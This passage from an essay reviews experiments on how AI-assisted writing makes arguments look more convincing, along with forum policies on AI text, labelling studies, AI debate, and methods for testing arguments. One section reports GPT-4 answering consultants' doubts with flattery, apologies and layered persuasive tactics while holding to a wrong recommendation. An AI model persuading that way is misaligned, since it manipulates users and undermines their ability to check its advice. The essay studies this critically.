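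The results are less clear when both memos come from consultants with AI. Wrong recommendations scored slightly higher for coherence than right ones when consultants had GPT-4 alone, but right ones kept their lead when consultants also had the added guidance. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether AI made coherence a worse guide to which recommendations were right. Only 20 of the 105 wrong recommendations came from people without AI, so even the 0.6-point gap between right and wrong recommendations in that group could be due to chance. The experiment gives much better evidence that AI made both right and wrong recommendations seem more coherent.

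Separating right and wrong recommendations also creates a problem, because AI changed which consultants were in each group. About 15% of consultants got the case wrong without AI, and they were probably among the weaker ones. With AI, about 35% got it wrong, including many who would have been right without it and might have written a more coherent memo anyway. Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted for each consultant's coherence on an earlier task. Some of this difference may remain, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gain. If the additional consultants who got the case wrong would have scored 5.95 without AI, like those who were right without it, their presence in the group would add only about 0.35 points. Comparing all recommendations, right and wrong together, avoids this problem and shows the same pattern, with average coherence of 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4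 and guidance.

The graders judged how well each consultant presented a case, not whether to follow the advice, so their scores don't show that the wrong answers fooled them. The answers also differed in more than their prose, because GPT-4 could supply reasons too, and graders may have given credit for those.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also tested and revised the case several times to make sure that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful human help, so the fall in accuracy is not an estimate of how often AI misleads strategists. In another part of the experiment, 385 consultants planned the launch of a new shoe, a task chosen because GPT-4 could do it well. Graders rated the work of consultants who used the model 30% to 34% higher than the work of those who did not. A newer model might well identify the clues in the interviews. But a chief executive could not have told from the quality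 of the brand memos that this was a case GPT-4 got wrong.

### When consultants questioned the model

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when BCG consultants questioned GPT-4's answers. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, 72 consultants tried to check the answers while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

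Stackpole (2026), writing in Harvard Business Review, gives the number of consultants as 244 rather than 72. Both figures may be right. In the earlier experiment, Dell'Acqua, who also worked on this study, had 244 people use GPT-4 on the brand case, and the 72 may be those who questioned its answer. If so, about 70% of the consultants did not try to check the answer within the chat.

GPT-4 usually responded to those who did with more persuasion. It first added statistics and other information to support its original recommendation. If a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered her and promised to be open about its work, but kept the same conclusion. After more questions, its replies combined a wider range of appeals. Some presented it as a careful analyst by showing calculations or describing its errors as minor. Others cited precise-looking figures, or used "we" to suggest that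 it and the consultant were partners. It could tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and still recommend the brand she had doubted.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that large amounts of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgment. A chief executive reading a consultant's AI-assisted memo faces a related problem, because she doesn't see the consultant's chat with the AI. She may take the memo's extra comparisons and its reply to the obvious objection as signs that the consultant tested the idea thoroughly. But the consultant may have raised a good objection in the chat and copied a bad answer into the memo.

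Downes, a writer on educational technology, doubts that the study shows much. He points out that the model dates from 2023 and that language models were designed to respond as people do, so one told to "validate" an answer will naturally defend it. He also questions whether the case has a correct answer, since a business student might reasonably defend her own view against a professor's.

His doubt about the case is the easiest to assess. If this was the same brand case, as the descriptions suggest, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the official answer, which would be unlikely if the evidence were evenly balanced. His point about validation is stronger. A model that gives reasons when a person asks "Why this brand?" has done what she asked. The problem comes when she treats the reply as an independent check, because the model is explaining its own answer.

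The study also needs a comparison to show that the tactics changed anyone's recommendation. Researchers could randomly vary whether a model answers challenges with more persuasion or with a plain account of the evidence for and against its view, then count the right recommendations in each group. They would also need cases in which the model starts with the right answer, because standing by a recommendation under pressure is a fault only when the recommendation is bad, and a model that gave way to every challenge would abandon good advice too.

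### Ideas that look good on paper

In a 2026 essay in *EMBO Reports*, Colangelo and Galli argue that language models can defend a scientific hypothesis and its opposite "with equal eloquence", so researchers may confuse how plausible an argument sounds with how much evidence supports it. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but it also applies to strategy. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 60% chance that the company should invest in sportswear. If a model could have written an equally well-written memo for children's clothes, the quality of the writing in the sportswear memo is no reason to raise that figure. Only the memo's content can justify a change, for example if it reports sales that the manager didn't know about.

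Eloquence could still help readers judge the advice if the model had to leave out awkward facts or rely on vague claims to defend the worse option. In the brand case, it apparently didn't have to, because the spreadsheet contained plenty of support for the wrong brand. A consultant could write a coherent memo defending that choice without inventing anything.

Researchers can more easily tell when a report misstates its results if they can measure those results themselves. If a model devises a new way of training AI and writes a report calling it a great success, other researchers can run the method and measure the gain. A manager who reads an AI-written case for leaving a market has no similar measurement, so a comparable exaggeration could go unnoticed until the company has left.

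Even honest proposals can look better before anyone tries them. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts in natural language processing reviewed research ideas from other experts and from a language model, and found the model's ideas more novel. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

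The scores for the model's ideas fell more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The team had used a language model to rewrite all the original proposals in the same style, so smoother prose is unlikely to explain why the model's ideas had seemed better. Reviewers can apparently overrate a proposal because its content is plausible and its weaknesses show up only in practice, a problem that would remain even if every strategy memo were written equally plainly.

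The shoe project hints that some of AI's advantage lies in how it develops and presents a proposal. When footwear design specialists scored the consultants' full answers to all 18 tasks, AI raised the scores by 36% to 39%. When a group that included the same specialists scored individual shoe ideas, which the researchers had taken from the consultants' lists and shuffled, the gain was only 12% to 14%. The comparison is loose because the second exercise covered a single task and only creativity. Nobody made or sold any of the shoes, so the experiment can't show which ideas would have succeeded.

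### Forum rules on AI writing

Debates about AI strategy and safety have the same difficulties in an extreme form. People argue about how to control or govern systems that may not exist yet, and they may not learn for years who was right. Much of this debate takes place on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The moderators of both sites changed their rules on AI writing in 2026.

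Under LessWrong's previous rules, people who used AI had to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, include nothing they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators say that the last condition amounted to a ban, which they enforced inconsistently. Under the new rules, writers must put AI text in a marked block that names the model. This covers text that AI wrote, even if a person revised it, and text that a person wrote but AI substantially revised. It doesn't cover light editing by AI, or facts and arguments that a person found with AI's help but put into their own words. The site screens new posts with a program that detects AI writing and automatically rejects those that score too high.

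A moderator drew a rough line between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. The chatbot's version of the homework letter would be a borderline case because it reworded most of a very short text but added no new points.

The moderators draw heavily on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the same site. The essay argues that readers care mainly about the thinking behind the words people share, and that text from a language model has no such thinking behind it, so nobody should present it as a person's writing. The moderators think this conclusion holds even if models do have something like thoughts, because those thoughts still aren't the writer's. A writer who is asked why she is so confident of a claim may have to admit that she didn't write the sentence and isn't confident of it at all.

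This argument is weaker when everything a reader needs is on the page. The homework letter generalises from two schools, whoever wrote it. But people who write about strategy often ask readers to rely on their judgment, for instance by calling one risk much more serious than another. A reader may give such a statement some weight because she believes an informed person has thought about it. If a chatbot added it while smoothing a paragraph, she is relying on a judgment that nobody made.

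The moderators also say that AI editing often changes a writer's meaning, and that this is hard to notice because people tend to skim AI prose. One contributor came to a similar conclusion about drafts he had dictated and asked Claude to clean up, according to a later copy of the discussion on LessWrong. At first he defended the method, saying he was two thirds of the way through a long series written this way and had not noticed Claude adding or omitting points against his wishes. When he reread the drafts later, he found them "basically useless" and rewrote almost every sentence by hand. He mostly blamed his dictation, in which he had skipped steps that other readers would need. He had missed the gaps because he already understood the subject. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that a clean draft can hide gaps from its own author.

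Other writers objected that the rules lump together different uses of AI. A researcher who also dictates his posts and then edits the model's version feared that he would have had to label several widely read articles as something to ignore. A moderator replied that tidying up dictation was acceptable and that the detector would not have flagged those articles. The researcher then suggested letting writers declare that they stood by the text as if they had written every word. The moderator answered, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call", and said that even respected users had been getting it wrong.

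The EA Forum (2026) relies more on its readers' choices. Its moderators rejected a ban because AI helps some writers get their ideas across and some readers don't mind it. They also rejected leaving everything to readers' votes, because they had seen many posts that looked well worth reading but contained no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth surrounded by repetition. Readers discover this only after spending time on the post.

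At first, the forum asked writers to disclose their use of AI. Some people who had used it only for research, or not at all, added needless disclosures, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts they had barely touched. So since July 2026, the forum has used the detection program Pangram to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label, and writers can dispute the result.

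One reader of the forum argued that the labels track the wrong thing. A person can put a chatbot's bad argument into her own words and get no label, while someone who checks every step of her reasoning and works through many drafts with AI can still get one. A second reader replied that votes can deal with bad arguments but don't show whose words a post contains, and that he wanted to know when he was talking to a person. They disagree about what the rule is for. A label that shows who wrote the sentences suits a reader who wants human conversation, but it is an indirect guide to which arguments are weak.

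The label may still help her. If AI has made polished prose easy to produce, she can give less credit for polish in labelled posts and continue to give some in unlabelled ones. A contributor on LessWrong made a similar point by calling human writing a "proof-of-work", or evidence that somebody made an effort. This approach depends on the detector being accurate and on few people disguising their AI text. It could also lead her to dismiss a sound argument because of its label, in which case she would be more sceptical but no better at judging arguments.

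The disagreement extends beyond these forums. Quillette's *Show Us the Prompts* cites the commentator Richard Hanania, who thinks it shouldn't matter if a brilliant young thinker's work turns out to be entirely machine-written. Its author, who is not a native English speaker, welcomes AI proofreading and enjoys some AI stories and poems, but he loses interest in an essay that tries to persuade him once he learns a machine wrote it. He describes a popular political essay whose vivid prose impressed him until he grew suspicious and Pangram rated it 96% AI-written. Nobody in the comments seemed to have noticed. Hanania would presumably reply that this doesn't matter if the essay's argument was good.

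### Better advice with AI

AI can also help sound advice get taken seriously, since managers may not follow a good plan if the memo is muddled. In the BCG experiment, using AI was associated with a gain of 0.7 to 1.5 points in coherence among correct recommendations. If most advice managers receive is sound, AI will improve the presentation of a good idea more often than that of a bad one.

People who write in a second language could benefit most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants who were not native English speakers were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the right brand, after adjusting for experience, location and other differences. Their writing doesn't seem to have held them back at BCG, since their coherence scores did not differ reliably from those of native speakers. But BCG accepts only about 1% of applicants, and in an organisation with less practised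 writers, more of the good recommendations might come in memos that managers find hard to follow.

Both forums make allowances for people writing in a second language. The EA Forum recommends AI for correcting their grammar, and accepts a full AI redraft if the writer discloses it. LessWrong asks people who aren't fluent to write in their own language and have a model translate the text closely, without improving it. LessWrong's rule keeps more of the original argument, because the model isn't supposed to fill gaps or strengthen claims. But LessWrong is stricter with first-time posters, so a newcomer with a good idea and poor prose gets the least help. An earlier version of its policy barred newcomers from using any AI text.

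A commenter on that earlier LessWrong policy defended the caution by saying that people who can't write well "usually can't discern well either". They may therefore fail to notice when a model has produced something empty. That may be true of many posts the site receives, but it can't be assumed of everyone who writes badly in English. The BCG result illustrates that fluency in a language and skill in analysis are different things.

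AI can also improve the argument itself. Colangelo and Galli observe that a model can argue for either of two options, which means it can also give a writer the best case against the one she recommends. A strategist who works alone, or whose colleagues are reluctant to criticise her, may never have heard that case. The EA Forum recommends asking a model for feedback on a draft and then deciding which changes to make. This can expose a weak argument before anyone polishes it, and the writer may then change her recommendation or drop it.

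How much this helps depends on the objections and on whether the writer can judge them. A model can easily produce ten general risks, such as new competitors or rising costs, with a confident reply to each, and a memo that includes them will seem thorough. In the brand case, the important objection was in the interview notes, and a consultant had to see that it changed how to interpret the spreadsheet.

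## What helps readers judge the argument rather than the prose?

Readers can allow for a chatbot's polish only if they know the writer used one, and they seldom suspect it. An article in The Conversation describes two experiments in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. People who knew that AI had written a message tended to call the sender lazy or insincere. People who were told nothing about the author thought as well of the sender as those who believed a person had written it. Frequent AI users were no more suspicious than anyone else. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, likewise found that readers of professional-quality health messages did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it.

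Warning writers that software will scan their text may not make them do more of the writing. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned 12 of them about such a scan. Both groups mostly pasted in what the chatbot wrote. Judges asked to pick the "human" piece from each pair chose the warned writer's 54% of the time, but with so few writers, one or two people's style could explain this result.

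### Labels and warnings

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and members of the US Congress have proposed similar rules. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether such labels change how persuasive a message is in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They had 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and named no author to the rest.

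The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this shift by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). If the label weakened the messages at all, it probably removed less than a fifth of their effect. Over 90% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, which describes the version published in *PNAS Nexus*, Hedrih (2026) reports one exception, which is that older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The messages were also deliberately factual and logical, which may have made readers less suspicious of them than they usually are of AI text.

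In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025) report an experiment in which workplace emails were less persuasive when labelled as edited by ChatGPT. They recruited 308 professionals and analysed answers from 232. Participants read exchanges in which one employee of an invented marketing agency advised another. People had written all the emails, but half of the participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" after the sender's name. Some emails supported their advice with evidence such as statistics, and others only with personal opinion.

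The label lowered belief change by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Strong arguments changed beliefs by about 19 points more than weak ones, and the label did not reliably alter that gap. However, participants were estimating whether the other employee would follow the advice, so the 7 points may partly reflect how they thought a colleague would view ChatGPT.

The two labels also meant different things. One credited a policy message to an "expert" AI, while the other revealed that a colleague had used a chatbot on an email, which might look like a lack of effort. Results also vary across other labelling experiments. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes two. In one, people found arguments much less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. In the other, disclosure made little difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality.

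A label can also make readers reject more arguments without making them better at telling sound ones from weak ones. Suppose it lowers the share of sound arguments they accept from 80% to 71%, and the share of weak ones from 50% to 38%. Their sensitivity (d′) stays at about 0.85. If four in five of the arguments they read are sound, the share they judge correctly falls from 74% to 69%.

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning about AI-generated disinformation on 897 Canadians. Some watched a video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create political disinformation, and then all participants judged whether news items were genuine. Those who had seen the video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake, and the increase was similar for genuine and fake items. Their d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, was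 0.14, against 0.12 for people who had seen no such video, so neither group did much better than guessing. The standard measure of response bias did not differ reliably between the groups either, which suggests that the extra suspicion was slight.

Labels can also make it harder for readers to take in the content. In *The disclosure dilemma*, people who were told at the outset that AI had produced a health message retained 17% less of its information. Telling people afterwards damaged trust in the source more. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. A board member who sees a label on the homework letter may trust it less, but she still has to notice that two schools are too few.

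### Taking the prose away

She could instead rewrite the argument as a bare list of premises and a conclusion. Consider an invented memo to the managers of a supermarket chain:

> Customers are embracing convenience, and our app is at the heart of that shift. App orders have doubled in a year, and customers who use the app spend 30% more each month than those who shop only in our stores. By promoting the app to every customer, we can therefore extend this higher spending across the whole business.

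It helps to start with the conclusion, in words plain enough to be wrong: if we get more customers to use the app, they will spend more. The next step is to list only the statements that the writer offers as reasons for it. The opening sentence drops out, because it sets a mood without supporting anything. That leaves two premises:

1. App orders have doubled in a year.
2. App users spend 30% more each month than customers who shop only in stores.

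The first premise shows that the app is popular, but it is little evidence that the app makes anyone spend more, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second. A manager can test whether that is enough by trying to imagine a case where both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Perhaps the chain's biggest spenders installed the app first because they had the most shopping to do. They would have spent 30% more than other customers anyway, and persuading everyone else to install it would not increase sales.

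The argument needs a third premise, that using the app causes people to spend more. The polished version hides this gap with the phrase "extend this higher spending," which implies that the app produces the spending. Once the premise is on the list, the managers can see what evidence they need. They could compare customers' spending before and after installing the app. A better test would be to promote the app to a random half of the remaining customers and compare the two halves' spending.

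A reader who does this has to be fair to the writer. The memo's writer needs to assume only that new users will typically spend enough extra to cover the cost of the promotion. Claiming that the writer assumes every new user will spend exactly 30% more would unfairly make the memo look foolish.

In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, the conclusion is the claim, the stated evidence is the grounds, and the often unstated assumption that connects them is the warrant. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI tutor built around this model. One example is an argument that a politician is unfit for office because his friend was involved in scandals. The grounds may be true, so the tutor questions the warrant, that a friend's scandals show the politician is incompetent. If a student gives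 no evidence, the tutor asks for some, and if the evidence doesn't connect to the claim, it asks what assumption would connect them.

In an earlier trial with simulated students, the researchers found that an ordinary chatbot made a poor tutor. It never explicitly challenged the student in 53% of the conversations, and in 60% it repeated the student's points without adding anything. Twenty people who tried the new tutor rated its teaching above that of ordinary chatbots, but the researchers did not measure whether people became better at finding flaws by themselves.

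Teachers also use argument mapping, in which students draw each premise as a box and connect it to the claim it supports. A map of the supermarket memo would have an obvious gap. A good trial of mapping or fallacy training would include sound arguments, to test whether students had started seeing fallacies everywhere, and polished texts they had not seen in class. General instruction may not be enough, since the physicians who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had completed 20 hours of training in AI.

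### Asking a model to find the flaw

A reader who lacks the time or skill to restate an argument can ask a language model to criticise it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes early experiments in which a model's critiques helped people find problems in text and bugs in code. Such critiques are useful only if the model can recognise bad reasoning.

In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) had GPT-4 sort educational examples into 13 types of fallacy. It named the right type 40% of the time, and 49% when the researchers first had a model write questions about each argument's explanation, purpose and possible counterarguments. In *Follow My Lead* (2025), the best model reached 62% on a classification task. Today's leading models reason far better than the ones in these studies, so these scores probably understate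 how well they can identify fallacies.

GPT-4's scores also don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a sound argument, because the 13-type collection contains none. A reader who asks a model for flaws may get a list of them even if the argument is sound.

A model may also withdraw a criticism in response to a bad rebuttal. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) first checked that models answered a factual question correctly and kept their answer when someone merely stated a falsehood. They then presented up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4 avoided switching to a wrong answer 71% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, 90%. The arguments included invented facts as well as bad logic, so some of the switches may have been due to the invented facts. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, but the results suggest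 that a manager who wants a second opinion on a memo should ask for it in a fresh chat, without the author's replies to objections.

### When the critic is wrong

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI's output help people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict and was correct on only 60%. Some participants worked alone, and others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

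When the AI was right, people who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made people reliably less accurate than those working alone when it was wrong.

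Readers have to draw their own inference from a quotation, whereas an explanation draws it for them in fluent prose. That could be why the quotations did less harm, although Jain and colleagues did not vary the fluency of the explanations. The advantage also depended on the readers. In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score made readers less accurate overall.

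An AI that argues for a wrong answer can do much more damage. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Each person answered, questioned a GPT-4o adviser that argued for one side, and then answered again. The researchers assigned the adviser's side at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

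| Person's first answer | Adviser's side | Sessions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When the adviser was right, overall accuracy rose from 62% to 84%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. Across both cases, people finished slightly less accurate than they had started. A wrong adviser talked many people out of a correct view, but the adviser did not cause every switch in the table, since about 10% of people who began with the right answer abandoned it even when the adviser agreed with them.

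These people had to judge facts they couldn't check. Criticism of an argument is often easier to verify. If a model's criticism is that the supermarket memo doesn't report what app users spent before they installed the app, a manager can check this by reading the memo. A claim that similar apps have failed elsewhere would be harder for her to check.

### Hearing the opposite case

Rahman and colleagues also tested debates in which two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and the person could question both. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among people who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and began with the right answer, about 13% switched to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 36% after hearing a single adviser.

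A debate always includes someone arguing for the right answer, while the single adviser did so only half the time. That may explain much of the difference, and it is also a practical reason to ask for the opposing case. A manager who reads one memo is like a person with a single adviser. If she has the same model write the best case against the recommendation, she can compare two similarly polished cases. But as the essay on arguing both sides implies, the worse option may also get an excellent case.

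*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because the 92 people started below the 50% that guessing would give. They gave 38 correct answers before the debates and 53 after. If the debates had confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The final accuracy of 57.6% is not, by itself, reliably better than chance for a group that size. But another 127 people read debates in the same format before taking part in a group discussion, and their accuracy rose from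 52% to 63%. Together, the two groups reached about 61%, which guessing would rarely produce.

The discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 62% afterwards. Combining people's separate judgments worked better. When Carro and colleagues counted votes within small groups, giving more weight to confident people, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A school board could do something similar by having members record their verdicts on a letter before anyone speaks.

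Having another model judge the argument is less dependable. When the models were not told beforehand what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Showing readers two opposing cases may not help if neither side rebuts the other. Jain and colleagues showed some people two AI analyses with opposite verdicts and no rebuttals. This neither helped people when the AI's original verdict was right nor hurt them when it was wrong, and the researchers suggest that people may have ignored the analyses. Rahman and colleagues' debaters had three rounds to attack each other's points, but the two studies' tasks differed in so many other ways that the better results can't be attributed to the rebuttals alone.

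### Judging first and taking longer

Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less blindly on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its advice. This fits the finding that physicians and laypeople deferred more to a recommendation that came first. But everyone in Rahman and colleagues' experiment answered before hearing the adviser, and about half of those who were right still gave way when it disagreed. Answering first evidently offers limited protection, though the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without it, because no group skipped that step.

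Readers of a memo often have nothing to judge until they see its argument, but they can look at the underlying figures first or write down what evidence would persuade them. A manager who had written "do people spend more *after* they get the app?" would be unlikely to accept a comparison between app users and everyone else.

There is less direct evidence that giving readers more time helps. None of the experiments on debate or fact-checking randomly gave some people longer than others. The readers who approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF had only three minutes per question, so a longer limit might have helped them. But people who spent longer tracing the steps in AI reasoning texts did no better than those who hurried, and slowing people down with hard-to-read fonts does not reliably improve their reasoning. Extra time is more likely to help if readers have a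 specific task, such as listing the premises or checking a figure.

### Checks that ignore the prose

Mathematicians can check an argument without relying on its prose. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in formal code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Neither the elegance of the proof nor the confidence of any commentary affects the result.

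If someone could write the supermarket memo in such a language, the checker would reject the step from the two premises to the conclusion. It would accept the argument once the author added the assumption that using the app makes people spend more, but it could not verify that assumption. Prose can also mislead readers about a valid proof if the English summary overstates the formal theorem, so someone still has to compare the two.

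Strategy has no kernel. The nearest substitute is a forecast precise enough to turn out wrong. Instead of writing that the app will "transform customer value", the author could give a 70% chance that, six months after the chain promotes it to a random half of customers, that half will be spending at least 5% more than the rest. The managers can then score her with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

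Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Her score would be 0.09 if the increase happened and 0.49 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Rahman and colleagues applied the same measure to people's confidence in their final answers. The average score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser, so people in the second group would have done better by reporting 50% confidence every time.

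Managers need many forecasts to judge a forecaster, because events to which she rightly gives a 70% chance will fail to happen three times in ten. She can also improve her score by choosing easy questions, and a persuasive memo can influence what the managers predict. Only the scoring is independent of the prose, and it comes after the decision unless the managers run a trial first.

A quicker approach is to look for cruxes. A crux is a claim that would change someone's mind about the conclusion if she changed her mind about the claim. Suppose one manager supports the app promotion and another opposes it. They could spend weeks exchanging better and better memos about convenience and customer loyalty. If each instead names what would change her mind, they may find that both their views depend on whether customers spend more after installing the app. The chain's own records could largely settle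 that, regardless of how well either manager writes.

Arguments about the safety of future AI systems are harder to settle by scoring forecasts, because the main disagreements are often about systems that nobody has built. People can instead forecast earlier events, such as whether a safety method will still work on next year's models. But the argument then also depends on the premise that success next year makes success with much more powerful systems likely, and readers can't use forecast scores to judge that premise.
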